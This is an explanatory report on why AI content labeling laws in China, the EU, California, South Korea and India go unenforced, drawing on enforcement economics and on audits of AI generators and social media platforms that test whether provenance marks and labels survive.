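# Why AI content labeling rules go unenforced and what would make them stick

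## What the labeling rules require and whom they bind

AI content labeling rules are laws that require someone to disclose that an image, video, sound recording or text came from an AI system. China adopted detailed rules in March 2025 and has applied them since 1 September 2025. South Korea and India followed early in 2026, and the main duties in the European Union and California took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers in all these places worried that synthetic media had become cheap to make and convincing enough to be used for fraud, impersonation and false news, and that viewers had trouble telling it from the real thing.

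Much AI-made content still circulates without a label. Three explanations are possible. Firms and creators may gain by leaving labels off. Regulators may hold back because their governments also want the AI industry to grow. Enforcement also takes a lot of work, since someone has to find the unlabeled fake among millions of uploads and then work out who should have labeled it. How far each explanation holds depends on what the rules require, because some unlabeled content doesn't break any of them.

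### Marks and classifiers

A provenance mark is any sign, visible or hidden, that records that AI made or altered a piece of content. The simplest is a visible label, a notice people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. For sound recordings, China's rules allow a short tone, a long one, then two short ones, which is Morse code for "AI", though this informs only listeners who recognize the signal.

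A metadata mark is a record of origin stored in the file alongside the content, much as a phone stores the date and place of a photograph. The industry standard for signed metadata marks is C2PA, which users see under the name Content Credentials. The provider signs the record with a cryptographic key, so any later change to it can be detected. As TechInformed points out, the signature does not prevent removal. Once the whole record is deleted, the file looks like an ordinary one.

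An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal embedded in the pixels, sound or wording of the content. Because the signal is part of the content, it can survive processing that removes the metadata. But people need the right software to read it, which usually comes from the company that added the watermark.

When a file carries no mark, a regulator has to rely on a classifier, software that guesses from the content alone whether AI made it. A classifier can miss AI-made content or produce a false positive, flagging a human's work as AI-made. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls this method forensic detection and describes it as not mature enough to meet the EU's legal standard. A classifier's result therefore gives a regulator grounds for suspicion but little proof.

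### One clip, from the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone uses a phone app to make a ten-second, photorealistic clip of a flooded street, and posts it. The provider, the firm that offers the AI system, can add all three kinds of mark when the clip is generated, but providers differ in which ones they add. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated images and videos with ten popular tools and inspected the files. Google's Gemini added metadata, a C2PA signature, a SynthID watermark and a visible label. They found only a visible mark on output from Luma, a video and image generator.

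In China, an app store must ask whether an app generates content and review the developer's labeling materials. This check happens before anyone has made a clip with the app, so the store doesn't see the flood video.

Next the creator downloads the clip, perhaps crops it, adds music and exports it again. Cropping can cut off a corner label. Re-exporting, taking a screenshot or changing the format can wipe the metadata, as OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes. The creator can also restore the disclosure at this stage by ticking the platform's box for AI-made content.

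The platform, a service that distributes content uploaded by others, can then read the metadata, query a watermark detector or run a classifier. If any of these indicates AI content, or if the creator ticked the box to disclose it, the platform can show a label next to the post. But platforms also process every upload, which can also remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. So a clip that one platform labeled correctly can reach the next with few signals left to detect.

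Viewers see whatever label the platform chooses to display. On YouTube and Instagram, some labels appear only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to reach. A suspicious viewer can submit the clip to a provider's public detector, but for now that often means guessing which provider's tool made it.

### China: a duty at every step

Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) jointly issued China's Measures, which assign duties to every party on that route. AGORA's English version, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add metadata to everything they generate, including their name or code and a reference number for the item. They must add a visible label only where the content could confuse or mislead the public. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025,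 specifies the technical details, including the dimensions of visible labels and how to write the metadata into each file format.

China's wide-ranging labeling rules make invisible watermarks optional and so rely on the kind of mark that is easiest to lose. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, wrote that watermarks are sturdier but that many small and medium-sized sites lack the skill to handle them, according to an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). For similar reasons of cost, the hidden record lists only the last platform that carried a file.

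Article 9 allows a provider to supply output without a visible label if the user requests it. The provider's service agreement must first spell out the user's labeling duties, and the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. The file still carries the metadata mark. The user becomes responsible for the visible disclosure, since Article 10 requires anyone who posts AI-made content to declare it. The lack of a visible label on an image from a Chinese generator is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the provider broke a rule.

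Platforms must sort content that shows signs of AI generation into three categories, which Inside Privacy (2025) calls confirmed, possible and suspected. Content is confirmed when its metadata identifies it as AI-made, and the platform then labels it AI-made. It is possible AI content when the metadata doesn't identify it as AI-made but the user declares AI use, and the label then warns that it may be AI-made. Suspected content has neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform has detected a visible label or other traces of generation. In all three cases, the platform also writes its name and a reference number into the file.

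OCPL reads the rules as requiring platforms to look actively for those traces, but Yu, writing from inside the agency that enforces the rules, states that they don't make detection mandatory. The wording of Article 6 favors Yu, because a platform has to label suspected content only once it has detected something. A platform that never noticed the flood clip, which was stripped of its metadata and posted without a declaration, has arguably complied, even though the clip's creator has not.

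Article 10 also forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or from supplying tools for doing so. The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves punishment to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities under other laws and regulations.

### The European Union: strict on generators, lenient on posters

The EU AI Act splits labeling duties between two parties. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover computer code or routine editing such as spellchecking and color correction.

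Article 50(4) binds deployers, meaning any person or body that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure requirement is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical.

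The exemption for personal use is wide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt from the Act individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption ends where a person regularly earns money from the activity. Whether the flood clip needs a label may therefore depend on whether its maker runs the account as a business, which neither a viewer nor a regulator can tell from the clip.

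Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help users spot AI-made content, but does not require it. A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections or public security. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures they could take. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that this is not a direct legal obligation, although Commission guidance on elections treats it as a clear expectation. The Act also holds platforms to their own terms of service. In August 2026, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube each required creators to label at least some realistic AI-made content, but X did not.

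Together, these provisions leave a gap. If the provider marked the flood clip properly and a private person posted it for fun, the AI Act does not require anyone to show viewers a visible label. The only remaining duty is the weaker one on very large platforms.

The Code of Practice, published in June 2026, translates Article 50 into technical commitments for its signatories. Signatories that provide generators commit to marking images, audio, video and formatted documents with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA currently fits the description of the signed metadata layer. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Providers must also offer free detectors, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers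 and researchers get unlimited free access. By 2 February 2027 the detectors must work together in some way, for instance through a public signpost in the file that shows viewers which detector to use.

The Code's section for deployers specifies how a visible label should look and where it should appear, and a standard EU icon is available. The Code's only provision for platforms encourages them to preserve metadata.

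Signing is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) counts 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that signing gives no safe harbour, because authorities can still investigate whether a signatory does what it promised. Firms that don't sign must prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

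Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII*, a breach of Article 50 carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two figures.

### California: large firms and a daily fine

California's AI Transparency Act reaches fewer parties. It binds providers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. The Act requires these providers to embed a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, and to give the public a free tool that detects it. It does not require ordinary users to label the AI-made content they post.

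A 2025 amendment, whose text is in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), extends the requirements to more companies in stages. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check what they distribute for provenance data, show users what it reveals, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that fail to add the required marks. From 2028, camera and phone makers must turn on hidden marks by default in new devices, so that genuine recordings also carry proof of origin.

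Legislators have already amended the platform duties again. The version in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, extends the ban on stripping marks to files that users download. It also exempts platforms from acting on marks that do not fit a widely adopted standard. Neither version requires platforms to run a classifier on unmarked content, so if the flood clip arrives without a mark, the platform has nothing to disclose.

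The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and device makers, but the clause on daily counting doesn't cover hosting sites. At one violation a day, a provider that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a trivial sum for the largest AI companies. A court might count more than one violation a day, which would raise the total. Gonzalez reports in *Compliance Week* that the state of Washington plans similar requirements from January and that Oregon and New York are likely to follow.

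### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act binds businesses that offer AI products or services. They must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, mark its output, and clearly disclose synthetic media that people could mistake for reality. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

India put its labeling duties into its rules for internet intermediaries. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and embed metadata or a similar identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. That goes further than China's rules, as China's regulator describes them. The main threat to an intermediary that ignores India's rules is losing its legal immunity for what users post.

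| Party bound | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: providers | Metadata mark on all output; visible label where it could mislead | CAC; telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities | No sum in the Measures; other laws apply | 1 September 2025 |
| China: app stores | Ask about AI functions; check labeling materials | Same | Same | 1 September 2025 |
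| China: platforms | Read metadata; label confirmed, possible and suspected content | Same | Same | 1 September 2025 |
| China: users | Declare AI-made posts; leave labels intact | Same | Same | 1 September 2025 |
| EU: providers | Machine-readable marks and means of detection | National market surveillance authorities; the EU's AI Office for systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 (older systems: 2 December 2026) |
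| EU: deployers | Visible disclosure of deepfakes and some public-interest text | Mainly national authorities | Same | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: very large platforms | Reduce systemic risks; labeling is one listed measure | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover (Digital Services Act, Article 74) | From August 2023 |
| California: large providers | Hidden mark; free public detector | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | 2 August 2026 |
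| California: large platforms | Detect, show and preserve standard marks | Same | Same | 1 January 2027 |
| California: model-hosting sites | Not knowingly offer generators that leave out the marks | Same | $5,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California: device makers | Hidden marks in new devices by default | Same | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea: AI businesses | Advance notice; marks on output | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
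| India: intermediaries | Labels and metadata; large platforms verify users' declarations | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology; courts | Loss of immunity for user content | 20 February 2026 |

### Four meanings of "unenforced"

Some unlabeled content is lawful, such as the flood clip from a private individual in Europe, and enforcement would not change that. When unlabeled content does break the rules, the complaint that nobody enforces them can mean four different things.

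Some labeling duties have not taken effect yet. For example, a platform that strips provenance data from a Californian's video in December 2026 does not violate the state's platform rules, because they start in January 2027. Such a gap closes only when the start date arrives, and legislators could still move that date.

A duty can also be in force while nobody checks compliance. A firm deciding whether to comply considers the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. If that probability is near zero, the expected penalty is small even when the fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. A regulator may fail to check because checking is expensive, or out of forbearance, a choice not to enforce a rule that it has the power and means to enforce. In both cases, outsiders see no record of enforcement. Violations that are easy to detect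 help to distinguish the two. Anyone can find out in an afternoon whether a large provider offers a public detector, so a regulator that ignores a missing one can hardly cite the cost of detection.

Officials also find some violations and leave them unpunished. They may send a warning, order a correction or wait out a grace period, as South Korea's government is doing with its fines. Yu promises strict treatment for Chinese platforms that "repeatedly refuse" to fix problems, which suggests that a first offense normally ends in a correction. This can be forbearance or a sensible way to bring firms into line, depending on whether they comply afterwards.

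Finally, penalties may not change behavior, either because the fine is smaller than the profit from leaving labels off or because the pressure ends too soon. China relies heavily on campaign enforcement, which means short, intense, publicized drives against violations instead of steady inspection. OCPL's analysis reports that many plainly AI-made videos on WeChat and Rednote still had no labels in early June 2026, when a new campaign was under way. This observation comes from one person's browsing, so it doesn't show how common such videos were or whether there had been more of them before the campaign.

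## What the economics of enforcement predicts

A firm that cares only about profit will compare what labeling costs with what it can expect to pay for leaving labels off. Economists trace this way of thinking to Gary Becker of the University of Chicago. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a firm facing a fine, this means that it complies when

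c < p × F

where c is the yearly cost of labeling, p is the probability that a regulator catches and punishes the firm that year, and F is the fine. The cost includes lost views and sales as well as engineering work.

Suppose a firm saves €2 million a year by not labeling. If the fine is €15 million, labeling is cheaper once the chance of punishment exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. If the fine is €0.5 million, the firm comes out €1.5 million ahead even when punishment is certain, so better detection won't deter it. Similarly, South Korea's maximum fine of roughly $20,000 can deter only firms that save less than that, unless the government can impose it repeatedly.

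Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, points out that the firms that comply with a rule are those whose compliance costs are below the expected penalty. A somewhat larger fine therefore changes the behavior only of firms whose costs were slightly above the previous expected penalty.

The probability p also has two parts. A regulator finds a violation and can prove it with probability d, then decides to punish it with probability s. If it finds half of all violations and punishes one in ten of those, p is 5%, and a firm deciding whether to comply faces an expected fine of only €750,000 rather than €15 million. The three explanations for missing labels correspond to different parts of this calculation. Private gain raises c, the cost of detection lowers d, and forbearance lowers s. Forbearance can also lower d, because a regulator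 that would rather not find violations can stop looking.

### Why regulators can't just raise the fine

Investigations use staff and money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, a government does best by catching very few of them and fining those few heavily. A 1% chance of a €200 million fine deters these offenders as well as a 20% chance of a €10 million fine, and requires far fewer investigators. His conclusion fails if offenders like taking risks, because they then respond more to the odds of punishment than to its size. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believed offenders behave this way.

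Statutes also cap fines, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A two-person app developer with €50,000 in the bank cannot pay a larger fine than that, however high the statutory maximum. Heyes describes how large companies can exploit this by moving their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) found another limit in how penalties compare with one another. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, if the fine for omitting a visible label is the same as for stripping every mark from a file, a firm that has decided to break the rule has no reason to leave the metadata in place. Fines therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offense, which keeps them low for lesser ones. Mookherjee and Png's *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994) concludes that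 the law should permit some very minor harmful acts. The EU's exemption for spellchecking and color correction fits that advice.

Larger penalties can also lead firms to spend money on avoiding punishment instead of complying. In one model that Heyes surveys, firms make their plants hard to inspect, for instance by adding clean areas built only to occupy the inspector. More frequent inspections or heavier fines can then increase pollution. More thorough inspections reduce it, because they make hiding less useful. An AI provider could similarly rely on a watermark that only its own software can read, so a regulator would have to trust the firm's own reports.

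Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, as Stigler observed. If compliant firms face a probability q of being fined by mistake, complying saves money only when c < (p − q) × F. The firm that would save €2 million by not labeling would face a 20% chance of a €15 million fine, an expected penalty of €3 million, so it labels. If firms that label also run a 10% risk of the same fine, labeling reduces the expected penalty by only €1.5 million, and the firm stops labeling. A regulator could easily make this mistake by fining a provider whenever one of its clips appeared online without a mark, since a user or platform may have removed the mark.

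### How small fines can still work

Regulators can often impose only small fines, but pollution rules show that these are sometimes enough. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average fine of $221. Yet American firms complied with such rules most of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested that this happens because regulators can treat firms according to their record. A firm caught violating the rules moves into a group that faces more inspections and higher fines. It can return to the lenient group only after an inspection finds it complying.

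In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), complying in the strict group cost 200 a round, inspectors came half the time, and the fine was 300. The expected fine was therefore 150, so a firm considering only one round would violate. But a firm that complied had a 45% chance of moving back to the lenient group, where violating cost only 10 a round on average, and this prospect made complying less expensive over time. With a 90% chance that the game continued after each round, a firm in the strict group could expect to pay 1,500 in total if it never complied and about 880 if it complied until it was released.

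Even so, a firm following its best strategy in this example breaks the rule again as soon as it returns to the lenient group, and complies only about 31% of the time overall. When Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play for money, the students responded to the incentive, but much less sharply than the model predicts. In the strict group, they complied in 63% of their choices when a compliant inspection had a 90% chance of leading to release. They complied in 51% when that chance was 10%, although the theory predicts no compliance at that level. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result may also fail when firms have different costs and the regulator doesn't know them.

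The method works only if the regulator can recognize repeat offenders, so it suits AI providers and large platforms better than anonymous accounts, whose owners can open new ones. Firms must also be able to leave the strictest group. Cason and Gangadharan note that in a harsher version, where repeat offenders stay in that group permanently, even occasional false positives eventually put every firm there. A regulator that used classifier results to build firms' records would run into this problem.

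Regulators can also save on detection by rewarding firms that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proposed charging violators who confess the amount they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. If a firm faces a 10% chance of a €1 million fine, it can confess and pay €100,000. Violating is no more attractive than before, but the regulator no longer has to investigate the firms that confess. A provider that finds that a software update has switched off its watermark could report the fault on these terms. However, the less likely detection is, the less a firm would pay to confess, and a firm with no chance of being caught would pay nothing.

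### When the next party deletes the mark

So far each firm has made its decision alone, but a label reaches viewers only if the provider adds a mark, the creator leaves it in place, and the platform preserves and displays it. Suppose that 90% of AI-made clips start with a mark, 70% of those keep it through editing, and platforms display a label on half of the clips that still have the mark. Viewers then see a label on about 32% of AI-made clips. Forcing every provider to add marks would raise this only to 35%, while forcing every platform to display labels would raise it to 63%. These numbers are invented, but in general a regulator gains little by punishing the party in the chain that already complies most.

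According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), an invisible watermark can carry a pointer that helps recover metadata a platform has stripped. This works only if someone reads the watermark and follows the pointer.

Deletion also gives providers less reason to mark their output. A provider might add marks voluntarily to earn its customers' trust, but it earns less if nobody sees them. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that firms can improve their reputations just by announcing a watermark, without letting outsiders verify it. A robust watermark is costly and may soon be obsolete, so firms hesitate to be the first to adopt one. Platforms, in turn, have little reason to build software that reads marks if few uploads carry them.

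A company that owns both the generator and the platform controls more of the chain. For this reason, *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) discusses Meta and TikTok, which have built generators into their apps, as a separate case. If broken links between companies cause most label losses, clips that people make and post within one company's app should keep their labels far more often than clips that move between companies.

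### Gatekeepers and what they stand to lose

A government can punish those who could stop creators from breaking the rules, instead of pursuing every creator. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. App stores and social media platforms have a similar position in the labeling chain.

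Enforcing the rules against platforms is attractive because a regulator can watch a few dozen companies instead of millions of accounts. It can also check compliance cheaply with an upload test, which means posting content known to be AI-made and seeing whether the platform labels it. For a platform, p could therefore be quite high, even though almost no individual creator runs a serious risk of punishment.

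Gatekeepers weigh costs too, and a platform may earn money from the posts it is supposed to label. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this conflict. They assume that viewers value content less once they know that AI made it. Suppose a post earns 100 without a label and 50 with one, and the platform's detector catches 60% of hidden AI use. If the creator is caught hiding it, viewers value the post a further fifth less, and it earns 40. Hiding then earns 100 four times in ten and 40 the rest of the time, for an average of 64, compared with 50 for disclosing. The creator will hide AI use unless the platform also imposes a penalty of more than about 23 when it catches them.

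The platform's incentive to impose such a penalty depends on how valuable AI content has become. The platform takes a share of what creators earn, so it loses revenue whenever a label puts viewers off. In the model, its most profitable penalty is high while AI content is only moderately attractive, falls as that content improves, and eventually reaches zero. From then on, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit. The model doesn't include a regulator, but for the law to change the platform's incentive, a fine would have to exceed the revenue the platform loses by labeling.

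The wording of a gatekeeper's duty can also discourage checking. China's regulator interprets its rules as requiring platforms to label only the AI content they detect, so a platform can reduce its obligations by detecting less. California's ban on "knowingly" hosting noncompliant generators gives model-hosting sites a similar reason not to check. Requiring platforms to reach a certain score on upload tests would remove this incentive, because a platform that hadn't looked for AI content would fail.

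### The regulator's own costs and benefits

Regulators can't investigate every violation, so a firm's chance of punishment depends on how many others break the rules. If an agency can investigate 100 firms a year and 10,000 break the rules, each has a 1% chance of punishment, and deterring a firm that saves €2 million by breaking them would take a fine of more than €200 million. If only 500 firms break the rules and the agency knows where to look, the chance rises to 20% and a fine of just over €10 million is enough. The same budget can therefore keep compliance widespread once most firms comply, yet be too small to deter violations when most don't.

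This may justify campaign enforcement, because a short burst of inspections could bring enough firms into compliance for the agency's normal staff to keep them there. Heyes surveys related work suggesting that people are more willing to obey a rule when those around them do, and that intermittent bursts of inspection may then work better than steady inspection. If a campaign ends too early, however, too many violators remain for the normal staff to handle, and firms go back to leaving labels off.

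An enforcement agency's incentives may differ from the public's. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants for mislabeled furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of about $1.3 million plus overhead. He complained that no one could tell from such figures whether the agency was doing too much or too little. He wanted it to minimize the sum of consumers' losses and enforcement costs. An agency that reports only its number of cases has reason to pick easy ones, such as a badly placed label on a harmless cartoon, and ignore a damaging deepfake of uncertain origin.

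Industry can influence how much an agency does. Stigler noted that regulated firms may lobby to limit the agency's budget, or tie up its staff with demanding procedures. Shimshack and Ward (2019) add that regulators who impose penalties face political pressure from industry, communities and politicians. In the extreme case, which economists call capture, the agency serves the firms it should control.

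Competition between governments may add to that pressure. A country that enforces strictly bears most of the risk that AI firms will invest elsewhere, while viewers in many countries benefit from better-marked content. Each government therefore has an incentive to leave enforcement to others. But the threat of moving is weaker for labeling than for many other rules, because labeling duties usually apply wherever a firm offers its service. A provider that moves its headquarters out of Europe still has to mark the content it generates for European users. It could withhold or delay a product there, but it would lose sales.

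Forbearance, or choosing not to enforce a law, can also be a policy. In *Forbearance*, Holland (2016) studied street vending and squatting in Latin American cities and found that politicians sometimes withheld sanctions deliberately to win poor voters whom social programs had failed to help. Outsiders often blamed weak institutions for the lack of enforcement. Holland stresses that forbearance is revocable, and told Princeton Alumni Weekly that governments also often choose not to enforce laws that the rich tend to violate, such as tax laws.

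A government that spares AI firms, unlike one that spares street vendors, presumably wants investment and technological progress more than votes. But lenient enforcement has a similar practical appeal. Legislators can satisfy voters who worry about deepfakes by passing a strict law, and officials can then protect the industry by enforcing it leniently. Because the law remains in force, officials can quickly tighten enforcement after a scandal or an election.

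Regulators can sometimes increase compliance by being lenient. *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) describes agencies that tolerate violations in one area to obtain compliance in another. Suppose a firm must follow two rules that cost it 15 each, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for obedience to the other rule, the firm accepts because obeying one rule costs only 15. A labeling authority could likewise overlook missing visible labels while providers build durable watermarks. Leniency meant to protect the industry would not improve compliance elsewhere in this way.

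### Predictions that separate the three explanations

An empty enforcement record fits more than one explanation, so it does little to show which is correct. Asking what happens when only one condition changes is more informative. The table treats each explanation as if it were the only reason for missing labels.

| Observation or change | If private gain is the cause | If forbearance is the cause | If detection cost is the cause |
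|---|---|---|---|
| Where labels are missing most often | Where a label costs the most views or sales | Among firms that the government wants to promote | Where marks are easiest to lose and origins hardest to prove |
| A breach that anyone can check, such as a missing public detector | Officials fine the firm, which pays and carries on | Officials know and do nothing | Officials punish it, and firms comply |
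| The maximum fine rises tenfold | Compliance improves once the fine exceeds the gain | Little changes | Little changes while the chance of detection stays near zero |
| A cheap, reliable detector becomes available | More fines, but little more compliance | More known violations, but few more penalties | More penalties, followed by fewer violations |
| Political priorities shift, with the same budget and technology | Little changes | Cases rise quickly | Little changes |

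Private gain plays some part in every deliberate violation, because nobody would risk a fine without something to gain from leaving off the label. Gain alone explains persistent violations only if it exceeds the fine, so that a company would break the rule even if punishment were certain. That is plausible for a large company facing South Korea's maximum fine, but much less so for one that could be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover in the EU. There, the main explanation would have to be the low probability of punishment.

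Even when a breach is easy to check, a regulator in its first months may leave it unpunished because it is still hiring staff or giving firms time to correct mistakes. The evidence of forbearance would be stronger if a regulator had the staff and the proof, punished similar breaches elsewhere, and still spared the firms its government was promoting.

The explanations can also apply together, and then fixing one may achieve very little. Suppose a new detector raises the share of violations that officials find from 10% to 20%, but they still punish only one in twenty of those. The chance of punishment rises from 0.5% to 1%. The expected cost of a €15 million fine is then €150,000, still far less than the €2 million the firm saves by leaving labels off.

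## What audits of AI generators and platforms have found

A label can go missing when the provider makes the file, when the creator edits it, or when the platform processes and displays it. Audits have measured how often providers fail to add labels and how often platforms fail to keep or display them. They reveal less about creators, because outsiders can't see how a creator edited a clip before posting it.

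### Image generators before the EU duty applied

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty took effect. Ten belonged to firms that run their own models, such as OpenAI and Google. Thirty came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The other ten ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and apps.

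The researchers made at least two images with each generator. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then read each provider's documentation and any public code, extracted the images' metadata, and ran the public detectors for C2PA, Google's watermark and a common open-source watermark.

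An audit of 50 AI generators found machine-readable marks in the output of 19, or 38%. That count is generous because it includes five that marked only some of their test images and six that relied on plain metadata, which is easily lost. Only four generators automatically put a visible label on the test deepfake. Another five could show one, but let users remove it by unticking a box or paying for a subscription.

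Eight of the ten large firms that run their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of the small apps used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which offer a free watermarking tool with some of their models. The researchers often couldn't find that watermark in the apps' images, so somebody had left it out or switched it off. A European regulator would also have trouble reaching many of these firms, since only three of the 40 providers outside Hugging Face were based in an EU country.

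The share of marked output may have been higher than 38%, because the researchers could not detect a watermark if the provider kept both its existence and its detector private. Some apps also had no download button, and saving the image another way may have destroyed its metadata. The test covered only images. The duty had not yet begun, so an unmarked image broke no EU rule.

Some of the best-known generators have since added stronger marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked ten popular tools in September 2026 and found that all but Luma added machine-readable marks. Five of the ten had also been in the 2025 test, and all five were already marking their images then. Since that test, Grok has moved from plain metadata to signed C2PA metadata, and OpenAI and Runway have added a SynthID watermark to their images. The newer test left out the small apps and Hugging Face pages that did worst in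 2025, so it doesn't show whether they have improved.

### Seven companies without a detector

Ten days after California's detector requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published a census of public detectors conducted with the human rights organization WITNESS. The census covered 13 companies whose tools appeared to exceed the state's user threshold: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

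They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13. In 243 tests of the detectors they did find, only one recognized every image made with its own company's generator. Journalists therefore can't use the others to rule out that an image came from those companies' generators.

Indicator says the seven missing tools seem to breach current law. The legal position is clearer in California than in the EU, where only signatories of the Code of Practice had promised to build a detector and providers of existing systems had until 2 December to make their output detectable. If a California court counted one violation a day, each of the seven would have owed about $50,000 by the time the census appeared.

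The census has some weaknesses. It relied on outside estimates of web traffic to decide which companies the law covers, and the testers may have missed some companies' detectors. It also took place within days of the deadline, when some firms may have been days from releasing a tool. Even so, two small organizations were able to survey 13 large companies that quickly, without any power to demand documents.

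### Posting files that are known to be AI-made

In a test reported in October 2025, Indicator's journalists published 516 posts, each containing an AI-made image or video, on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they labeled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos made with its own in-app tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

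Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and described labeling as a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the development of C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. When a label is missing, an outside tester therefore can't tell whether the platform didn't check for the data or found it and didn't show viewers a label.

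Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105. Whether a file was labeled depended on the tool that made it, the platform that received it and the device the tester used to upload it.

File formats explain much of this pattern. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), OpenAI and Google recorded a file's AI origin in signed C2PA metadata, while Meta wrote it into an ordinary metadata field. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the ordinary field, so it caught all of OpenAI's and Google's files but none of Meta's. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used, so it missed Google's files and ended up with the same score as LinkedIn.

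IPTC maintains the vocabulary that all three generators used, so it has an interest in platforms reading it. But its account fits the scores well and suggests a simple remedy, which is for providers to write the information in both places and for platforms to check both. Meta had less excuse than most for the mismatch. As Indicator points out, Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that promotes C2PA, yet its own generator did not seem to add C2PA metadata.

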